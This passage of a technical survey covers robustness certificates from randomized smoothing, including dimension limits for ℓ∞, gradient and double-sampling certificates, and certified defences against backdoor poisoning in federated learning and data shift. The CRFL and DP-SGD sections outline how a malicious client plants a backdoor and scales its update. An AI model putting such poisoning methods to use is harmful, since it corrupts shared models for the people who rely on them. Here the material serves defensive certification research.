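For ℓ∞, the accuracy condition is stronger than it looks, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two pictures that differ in a single number can be 1 apart, and the condition requires smoothing to keep even these distinguishable. A real classifier doesn't have to distinguish them. Without this requirement, we could use Gaussian noise with σ = √n, or 388 for ImageNet. A class with 60% of the votes would then have an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, about 65 levels. This has little practical value, however, because the noise would also make ordinary photographs hard to tell apart. Two photographs that typically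 differ by 0.3 in each number would be only 0.3σ apart, and an ideal classifier given both in advance would pick the right one 56% of the time.

### Why a better divergence does not help

The robustness condition covers every base classifier with a given vote share, as an information-limited certificate must. The theorem therefore applies to the exact Neyman–Pearson radius, which the radius from a divergence ball cannot exceed. For a 99-to-1 vote under Gaussian noise, replacing KL with the exact bound increases the radius by 29%, whether the image has a thousand pixels or a million.

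Changing the noise can shrink the certified radius. With uniform noise on a box, the total variation certificate is exact, and a 99-to-1 vote on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00076σ, where σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate. Gaussian noise gives 0.042σ, about 55 times as much. Yang and colleagues also found in experiments that noise with spherical contours did better than noise with cubic ones. Their theory shows that, for votes that are barely won, the best contour is a cube for ℓ1, a ball for ℓ2, and for ℓ∞ a complicated polytope that a ball approximates to within a constant factor.

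A near-unanimous vote cannot overcome this limit either. To certify an ℓ∞ change of four pixel levels on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to get fewer than one vote in 10³³ wrong, and no feasible number of samples could verify that. The 2026 bounds of Zargarbashi and colleagues still satisfy the theorem's premise, since they depend only on the vote share and the size of the perturbation.

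The theorem covers two-class votes, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether an equally strong barrier exists for more classes. It does apply to current multi-class methods, which bound the top two classes separately. Yang and colleagues also note that the full-information certificate of Dvijotham and colleagues falls outside the theorem's premise, but they describe it as 100 times slower. Averaged scores would have to vary extremely little to help much here. With σ = 0.5, the χ² certificate for a one-level ℓ∞ change on ImageNet requires the score's standard deviation to be below 1% of its mean. For four levels, the variance would have to be about 10⁶⁴ times smaller than the squared mean.

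### Hayes's limit for generalised Gaussian noise

Hayes reached a separate negative result for KL certificates. The noise has density proportional to exp(−|z/σ|^p) in each coordinate, which is Gaussian at p = 2 and approaches uniform noise on a box as p grows. For even p, the KL divergence caused by a shift δ is

c₂‖δ‖₂²/σ² + c₄‖δ‖₄⁴/σ⁴ + … + ‖δ‖_p^p/σ^p.

The first coefficient is about p/2 for large p. With σ fixed, the divergence of any given shift therefore grows without limit as p increases, and the certified radius falls to zero. A larger σ would compensate, but the classifier would then have to classify much noisier images.

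This limit is specific to the KL bound and does not apply to smoothing in general. KL cannot certify any positive radius under uniform noise, so the KL radius must shrink to zero as the noise approaches uniform, in any norm. Total variation still certifies the small positive radius given above.

Hayes also reports "non-negligible" radii for ℓ3, ℓ4 and ℓ5, but these certificates cover fewer perturbations than the full balls of those radii. For ℓ4, the calculation requires both the ℓ2 and ℓ4 norms of δ to be at most the same number. A vector's ℓ4 norm never exceeds its ℓ2 norm, so the certificate covers only an ℓ2 ball, with radius 0.78σ for a 99-to-1 vote. Covering the whole ℓ4 ball reduces the radius to 0.12σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.045σ on ImageNet. This radius shrinks at the theorem's rate of n^(−1/4).

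Using a large finite p in place of ℓ∞ doesn't avoid the problem. For an ImageNet-sized input, the ℓp and ℓ∞ norms already differ by at most 13% at p = 100, but the rate in the theorem is almost as bad there as for ℓ∞. Hayes compares the volumes of the two balls instead and calculates that p would have to be about 1.35 million, but that test is needlessly strict.

### Adding the gradient

We can also use the noisy inputs that give us pA to tell how pA changes near x. With Gaussian noise, the gradient of pA is the average of w/σ², where w is the added noise and draws not classified as A count as zero. We need only the classifier's votes to estimate this, so the method is still black-box.

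Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), treat the classifier as the unknown and add the gradient as a constraint:

minimise A's share at x + δ over all classifiers with the observed share and the observed gradient at x.

If only A's share of the votes is fixed, the worst classifier returns A on the half-space where the likelihood ratio is below a constant. If the gradient of that share is also fixed, a linear function of position replaces the constant. In the worst direction for ℓ2, the likelihood ratio is convex and lies below a straight line only on an interval, so the worst classifier returns A between two parallel planes. A half-space has the steepest gradient possible for its share of the votes, so a smaller gradient rules it out and increases the radius, with the largest increase when the gradient is zero.

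| pA | Radius from votes alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.681σ |
| 0.9 | 1.282σ | 1.644σ |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 2.576σ |

The gain can be large for close votes, but the radius does not grow with n. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also derives the largest radius that the share and the gradient can certify. It calls the modest improvement a "meaningful negative result" because no method using only these two measurements can certify a larger radius.

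The gradient can help more in norms other than ℓ2 because it has a direction. If the gradient is nearly as large as possible, the classifier must be close to a half-space whose orientation we know. When such a gradient is spread over many coordinates, changing just one of them barely moves the input towards the boundary, so the ℓ1 radius can be much larger than the ℓ2 radius. If the gradient is spread equally over the three colour channels, an attacker who can alter only the red channel needs a perturbation up to √3 times as large as one who can alter all three.

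The experimental results are consistent with this. Mohapatra and colleagues recertified the networks of Cohen and colleagues and found only a marginal gain for ℓ2, but significant gains for ℓ1 and for ℓ2 changes to the red channel. They also found a small gain for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Certified ℓ1 accuracy was still lower than with uniform noise. However, uniform noise does poorly under ℓ2, and the Gaussian networks did best when both norms mattered.

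The number of samples required depends on how much of the gradient we need. Estimating the whole vector would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. At the speed of the standard ImageNet certificate, a trillion samples would take one graphics card about 35 years. Mohapatra and colleagues need far fewer because they estimate only the gradient's length in the relevant norms, using 200,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ certificate needs the gradient's ℓ1 length, which still requires a number of samples proportional to n, and they used 4 million for the CIFAR-10 result. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* addresses the same scaling with a modified noise, Gaussian dipole smoothing, for which the estimate has no explicit dependence on n.

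In principle, higher derivatives could remove the barrier completely. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier converges to the smoothed classifier everywhere. Knowing all its derivatives at x would therefore tell us its vote shares at every other input, and so exactly which perturbations are safe. This means the theorem of Yang and colleagues cannot extend to certificates that use all the derivatives. But each vote share has about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives at a CIFAR-10 image, and the proof does not show that derivatives up to some fixed order would be enough to beat the n^(−1/2) rate.

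### Votes under a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* adds a different constraint. We draw noisy inputs from the usual distribution P and from a second distribution Q, and record A's share under each. The minimisation then covers only classifiers that match both shares. If p and q are the two densities, the worst classifier returns A where

p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z),

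and the two multipliers are chosen to reproduce the two shares. The paper proves strong duality, so this loses nothing beyond the limits of the two measurements.

One extra distribution Q can be enough to certify the smoothed classifier's true radius. With two classes, if Q covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns A, then A's share under Q is 1. Together with A's share under P, this identifies the region almost completely, so the certified radius equals the true one. But choosing this Q requires already knowing the region.

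The paper's more practical theorem gives an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√n when n is large enough. For an ImageNet-sized input this is 7.8σ, about twice the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify under ordinary Gaussian noise. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which does not shrink as n grows.

The theorem requires noise with density proportional to ‖z‖₂^(−2k)·exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²)), with k close to n/2. The paper calls this noise generalised Gaussian, but it is not the noise Hayes used. In high dimension, ordinary Gaussian noise nearly always has length close to σ√n, so even a modest shift pushes almost all of it out of a ball of that radius. The length of the new noise varies much more. With the paper's ImageNet setting, k = n/2 − 4, about 57% of the noise falls inside this ball, and a shift of 0.02σ√n hardly changes that percentage, so if the base classifier returns A throughout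 the ball, A keeps its majority after the shift.

The weak point is that last condition, which requires the base classifier to be right for all perturbations up to about σ√n, fifty times the certified radius, except on a set of zero volume. The theorem transfers existing robustness from the base classifier to the smoothed one. The paper presents evidence that a well-trained ImageNet network may meet the condition for a significant share of inputs, but random samples can easily miss adversarial examples that occupy a tiny part of the ball. Once the paper allows for this sampling error, most of the growth with √n disappears.

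The measured gains are smaller but more reliable. Both methods in the table used 100,000 samples per input, which double sampling split equally between P and Q. The networks received ordinary noise training with the generalised noise.

| Certified accuracy | Radius 0.5, P only | Radius 0.5, P and Q | Radius 2.0, P only | Radius 2.0, P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 97.0% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
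| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 42.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 47.0% | 48.4% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The second measurement needs no extra queries in this comparison, but it requires numerical integration and a search for the two multipliers. A larger drawback is that it requires the generalised noise. According to the paper, ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate does as well or slightly better. Training designed for double sampling might narrow the gap, since existing training methods were developed for the standard certificate.

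### Restricting the inputs

If the attacker can change only m numbers, the barrier is lower, and no new measurements are needed. An ℓ∞ change of size R then has an ℓ2 length of at most R√m, so m replaces n in the conversion. A 10-by-10 colour patch contains 300 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to seven levels to every number in the patch, wherever the patch is. Over the whole picture, the same radius covers changes of up to a third of a level.

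In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) instead restrict the noisy inputs to a fixed set K, discarding those outside it and taking the classifier's vote among the rest. The minimisation therefore restricts both the original and the shifted noise to K and rescales each to total probability 1. The rescaling factor changes when the attacker moves the input, and the usual radius formula does not account for this.

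Applying the usual formula to only the retained votes can overstate the radius, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose σ = 1, and the classifier labels noisy inputs below −1 as 0, labels those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues found the same error in released code for AuditVotes, a defence that discards noisy inputs on which the network is not confident. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they verified 12 label changes inside the calculated radius.

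They prove that the usual formula is still valid when K is convex. For an arbitrary K, the shares among retained inputs do not guarantee any positive radius. There are two remedies, and neither needs more queries. The first, which is always valid, counts discarded inputs in the total, so each class's share is again an ordinary Gaussian probability. The second uses the Rényi divergence and requires a proof that the retained noise does not spread out too much as the input moves.

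They compared the two remedies on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a non-convex K for which they could prove the required limit.

| Images correctly certified | ℓ2 radius 0.2 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, counting discarded inputs | 725 | 0 |
| Filtered, Rényi divergence | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The Rényi certificate does much better than the other remedy, but discarding inputs still gives worse results than keeping them all. Discarding also cannot remove the dimension barrier, because for a fixed K the retained noise is another smoothing scheme and the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to it.

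## The same calculation for model weights, training data and data shift

The proof of the dual needs only a reference distribution ρ, a score φ and a ball large enough to contain every distribution an adversary can produce. It doesn't depend on z being a noisy image, so we can replace the noisy input with any other random object. We calculate the minimum over the ball in the same way, but each use needs its own argument for ε and gives its own kind of guarantee.

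| Random object | Reference distribution | Specification | Source of ε | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | Noise around x | One model's lead over a rival class | Calculated from the size of the perturbation | One prediction survives changes to x |
| Noisy weights | Noise around the trained weights | The lead among noisy models on one input | A bound on how far an attack can move the weights | One prediction matches that of a clean training run |
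| Randomly trained model and noisy input | Both, drawn together | The lead among these pairs | A privacy analysis of the training algorithm | One prediction survives changes to the training data and to x |
| Labelled example | The distribution behind the test set | A fixed model's accuracy minus a required level | An assumption about how far the data can shift | Average accuracy stays above the required level |

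### Noise on the weights of a federated model

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with many clients, such as banks or phones. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, each client trains on its own data for a few steps, and the server averages the updates. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some of its training inputs and giving them a label of its choice, so that the finished model assigns this label to any input with the pattern. It can also scale up its update to outweigh the honest clients.

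CRFL, the defence that Xie and colleagues propose, changes only what the server does. After averaging, the server shrinks the weight vector if it is longer than a set limit, then adds Gaussian noise before the next round. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final weights and classifies each test input by a vote among them. It reuses the same copies for every input, whereas input smoothing needs fresh noise for each one.

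The reference distribution is the Gaussian around the final weights, which may already be poisoned. The perturbed distribution is the Gaussian around the weights that training would have produced without the backdoor. This reverses the usual roles, because we observe the votes after the attack and ask whether the clean model would have predicted the same class. The KL condition on pA and pB is unchanged.

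### How far an attack can move the weights

To find ε, Xie and colleagues assume that all the attackers act once, in the same round. Their MNIST settings illustrate the bound for one attacker among 20 equally weighted clients.

1. The attacker adds a pattern of length ‖δ‖ to 5% of the images in each batch. If this changes the gradient for one image by at most L‖δ‖, it changes the gradient for the batch by at most 0.05L‖δ‖.
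2. The attacker takes 30 training steps with a learning rate of 0.001. By the CRFL bound, its weights end up at most 2 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05L‖δ‖ = 0.003L‖δ‖ from where clean training would have taken them.
3. The attacker multiplies its update by 10 and the server gives it a weight of 1/20, so the shared weights move by at most 0.0015L‖δ‖.
4. The paper's formula gives L = 4.12 here, and the noise has σ = 0.01. The shift is therefore at most 0.62‖δ‖ standard deviations, and its KL divergence is at most 0.19‖δ‖².

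Xie and colleagues bound the vote probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality. At a 0.1% error level, 1,000 unanimous votes show that pA is at least 0.941 and pB at most 0.059. The KL condition then allows ε up to 0.754, which corresponds to a pattern of length 2.0. The pattern in the experiments had length 0.1.

Step 2 depends on strong assumptions about training. The loss must be convex and smooth in the weights, and the learning rate must be small. Under these assumptions, a training step on the same data never moves two models further apart, so the attacker's changes add up but training doesn't amplify them. In a neural network, a small difference can grow at every step. Step 1 also needs a value for L, and Xie and colleagues say that computing it efficiently for general networks is an open question. They therefore tested only logistic regression, which has a single linear layer.

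The bound also assumes that the server knows the attacker's share of poisoned data, number of training steps and scaling factor. An attacker has no reason to reveal these values or keep them small. The server could avoid this problem by clipping each client's update to length C. A client's actions in that round could then move the shared weights by at most 2C times the client's weight in the average.

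### Gaps in the CRFL bound

The formula for L assumes that every input vector has length at most 1. Xie and colleagues justify this by scaling each number to between 0 and 1, but the whole vector can still be longer than 1. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9. Unless the images are also rescaled to length 1, a safe value of L is about 15, and the certified pattern shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.55.

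The certificate also covers only part of the attack. Its formula for L keeps the labels fixed, so the "clean" run still contains the attacker's false labels and leaves out only the pattern. That run also multiplies the attacker's update by 10, as the attack does.

On the other hand, the factor of 2 in step 2 is unnecessary because, by the triangle inequality, each training step adds at most the learning rate times the change in the gradient. If we drop this factor, use the safe value of L and include the false labels, the attack in the MNIST experiments moves the weights by at most 1.07σ. A unanimous vote passes the KL test up to 1.23σ, so the certificate would still cover the pattern and the labels together, though not the scaling. The exact Gaussian radius and the Clopper–Pearson bound would raise the limit to 2.46σ with the same 1,000 votes.

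Xie and colleagues also multiply ε by 2Φ(ℓ/σ) − 1 for every clean round after the attack, where ℓ is the limit on the length of the weights. This factor is meant to reflect how clipping and noise gradually erase the difference between the two runs. In theory the certified radius grows without limit as training continues, but in the experiments the largest radius did not grow. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, but exact arithmetic would give the same result, because their ℓ was more than 200σ and each factor therefore differs from 1 by less than 10^(−8,000).

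Another problem is that these factors compare the distributions of weights over all possible training runs, while the 1,000 voting models are copies of the weights from a single run. We can repair the argument by comparing that run with a clean one that uses the same batches and training noise. With a convex loss, later rounds cannot move the two runs further apart, so the value of ε from the attack round remains valid without extra factors.

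### How the certified radius varied

Xie and colleagues certified 10,000 test inputs from LOAN (a table of loan records), 5,000 from MNIST and 10,000 from EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters to the digits). More attackers, more poisoned data or a larger scaling factor all reduced the certified radii. More clients increased them, because each attacker had less weight in the average. More training noise allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy. The results were similar when the test inputs also contained the backdoor pattern.

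Most of these trends follow from the formula. For identical attackers, the radius is proportional to σ and inversely proportional to the number of attackers, if the votes stay the same. The experiments also show that the noisy models' votes were still good enough to get certificates. Noise on the final weights barely reduced accuracy, and most of the drop came from noise during training.

Replacing the plain average with RFA, an aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight, produced much larger radii. Xie and colleagues suggest using certified radii to compare such rules. The comparison is useful if the attacker's weight is small for every attack the certificate covers, but a low weight observed in one attack does not guarantee this.

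### Changing the training data and the test input together

CRFL compares two models on the same test input. A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later the test input, so a complete certificate has to cover both changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as one random process, in which each vote comes from a randomly trained model applied to a noisy copy of the test input. The paper calculates the privacy profile of the whole process and applies the two-part test from the section on hockey-stick divergences.

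DP-SGD, a standard algorithm in differential privacy, is one way to randomise training. At each step it includes each training example with a small probability, clips each included example's gradient to a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Clipping limits the influence of any example, so the bound needs neither a convex loss nor a value for L. The bound can therefore certify ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

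Their CIFAR-10 settings give an idea of the scale. Each step uses an example with probability 128/50,000, clips its gradient to length 1 and adds noise with σ = 3. The authors observe that such a step behaves almost like Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 × 50,000/128, or about 1,172. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so adding or removing k examples has roughly the effect of a Gaussian shift of

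k√3,125/1,172 ≈ 0.048k standard deviations.

A 99-to-1 vote survives a shift of 2.326 standard deviations, which corresponds to between 45 and 50 changed examples out of 50,000.

Adding Gaussian noise to the test input extends the certificate to perturbations of that input. Independent Gaussian shifts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a test perturbation of one standard deviation leaves √(2.326² − 1) = 2.10 for training. The limit falls by only about 10%, to roughly 44 examples. A certificate that split the 2.326 additively between the two attacks would leave only 1.326 for training, or about 28 examples.

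The authors also use Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which divides the training set into N fixed parts and trains one model on each. If we pick one of these models at random, k added or removed examples can affect at most a fraction k/N of the picks. When the test input has noise with privacy profile β(a), the profile of the whole process is

k/N + (1 − k/N)·β(a).

The attacker either hits the chosen part, in which case we assume the worst, or misses it and has only the test perturbation left. For 100 parts, Gaussian test noise and a two-class vote with pA = 0.9, the formula gives these limits:

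| Training examples added or removed | Certified ℓ2 radius at test time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | 0 |

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST produced joint certificates with both training methods. For attacks on the training data alone, the new analysis of DP-SGD certified higher accuracy than an earlier one based on Rényi divergence. The earlier analysis, by Liu and colleagues in 2023, wrongly assumed that changing k examples could alter the summed gradient no more than changing one could, when the change can be k times as large. The new paper reports this error and includes a corrected Rényi bound for comparison.

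A further experiment lets the attacker alter up to k MNIST training images slightly instead of adding or removing them. The method adds noise to the training images and multiplies the privacy profile by the total variation between two Gaussians a distance d apart. This works if d limits the combined length of all the changes. If each of the k images can move by d, the combined length can reach d√k, and the printed bound is too small. The bound also fails at thresholds below 1, where the profile always includes a constant that the proof drops. We can get the values below 1 from those above 1, because swapping the original and altered images gives another allowed attack.

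The main practical drawback of the DP-SGD certificate is that every independent vote needs its own trained model. With 100 unanimous models and a 0.1% error level, the largest certifiable shift is 1.50 standard deviations, or about 31 examples in the CIFAR-10 setting. With 1,000 models, it is about 50 examples. The models can be trained in parallel before deployment, but this takes much more computation than adding noise to an image. DPA needs only N models, though each is trained on just a small part of the data.

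All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The certificate covers changes to the data used in later training, but does not protect against poisoning of the ImageNet images or the downloaded weights.

### Accuracy under a shift in the data

The last use is for data shift, where a model with good test results may do worse because the data have changed, for example when a self-driving car trained on northern roads drives through a desert. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how far the model's average performance can fall. This use adds no noise and need not involve an attacker.

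Here ρ is the distribution the test set's labelled examples are drawn from, and ν is any distribution within Hellinger distance H of ρ, where the distance is the square root of the squared Hellinger divergence. Let g be a non-negative score for each example, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, with mean μ and variance V under ρ. The paper's proof uses the fact that a 3-by-3 matrix of inner products has a non-negative determinant. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice gives the same bound.

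Write c for E[√r], which equals 1 − H². Because r averages 1, the variance of √r is 1 − c². A covariance can't be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations, so

E[√r · g] ≥ cμ − √((1 − c²)V).

Cauchy–Schwarz also gives E[√r · g]² ≤ E[r · g] · E[g]. The first factor on the right is the average of g under ν and the second is μ. Therefore

E_ν[g] ≥ (cμ − √((1 − c²)V))² / μ,

provided the expression being squared is not negative. The bound also covers examples that ρ never produces, because g cannot be negative there.

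Low variance raises the guaranteed average because the adversary has fewer unusually bad examples to make more common. Suppose the mean score is 0.9 and H = 0.1. If every score is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.09 and the guaranteed average is 0.800. If the variance is 0.01, the guarantee rises to 0.854. If every score is 0.9, the guarantee is still only 0.882, because the new distribution can include some unfamiliar examples on which the score is zero.

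For accuracy, V is always μ(1 − μ), so the mean alone determines the bound. The bound is then exact over the ball, because it matches the Hellinger result for a vote between "right" and "wrong". A model that is right 90% of the time has the following guarantees:

| Hellinger distance H | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 25% |

Everything in the formula except H comes from running the model once on a labelled test set. Weber and colleagues allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a similar inequality for the variance. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, this correction lowers the 80% in the table to about 79%.

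Because the calculation takes little compute, it works for very large models. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, and to the language models BERT and DeBERTa on text classification. They report the first non-trivial guarantees of this kind at ImageNet scale. Earlier certificates used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and required a smooth model with a known bound on how quickly its output or gradient changes. On a small artificial problem where both approaches worked, the Hellinger bound was considerably tighter and did not weaken as the network grew.

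They also generated 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and on Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the bounds, usually by a wide margin. This was expected, because the bound is a theorem and random shifts rarely come close to the worst case.

The bound came much closer to the model's accuracy in a colour experiment. The training digits from 0 to 4 were green and those from 5 to 9 were red, and the model learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. A model that is always right on the original data and always wrong on the swapped data has an accuracy equal to the share of original data in the mixture, and the Hellinger bound gives exactly this value.

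### An assumed distance and an average guarantee

The ImageNet result shows that we can calculate the bound for a large model and a chosen H, but not how to choose H. In input smoothing, we choose the noise, so we can calculate ε. For DP-SGD, we can also compute the divergences, because we know the algorithm, once we have chosen how many examples an attacker may change. We don't choose how northern roads differ from a desert, so Weber and colleagues have to assume or estimate the distance.

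They describe estimating Hellinger distance from data as a largely open problem. Two finite sets of photographs normally have no picture in common, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance of 1, even if both come from the same source. We could instead compare a few summary features, or train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. By the data-processing inequality, both methods can only underestimate the true distance. A certificate needs an upper limit on the distance, so an estimate that is too low could make the guarantee false.

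Hellinger distance can also be large when the change is harmless. If a new camera leaves a faint mark on every picture, the old and new images have no overlap and H is 1, although the model may perform just as well. Even a small amount of unfamiliar data raises H considerably. If 2% of the new examples are of a kind that never occurred before and the rest are unchanged, H is 0.1. A model with 90% accuracy can then fall to 88.2% at worst, but the guarantee is only 80%, because the ball also contains distributions that make the model's ordinary mistakes twice as common.

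The guarantee is also weaker for individual cases than a certificate for one input. A model with an average accuracy of at least 80% can still always be wrong about some small group, and the guarantee doesn't identify which predictions are safe. Weber and colleagues' bound does account for correctness, because their test data have labels, but it applies only to the population as a whole.

The distance is easy to calculate when only the class frequencies change and we know the new ones. But then we can also calculate the new accuracy directly, by averaging the model's accuracy on each class, weighted by the new frequencies. The certificate is most useful when we don't know the new distribution, which is also when the value of H is hardest to justify.
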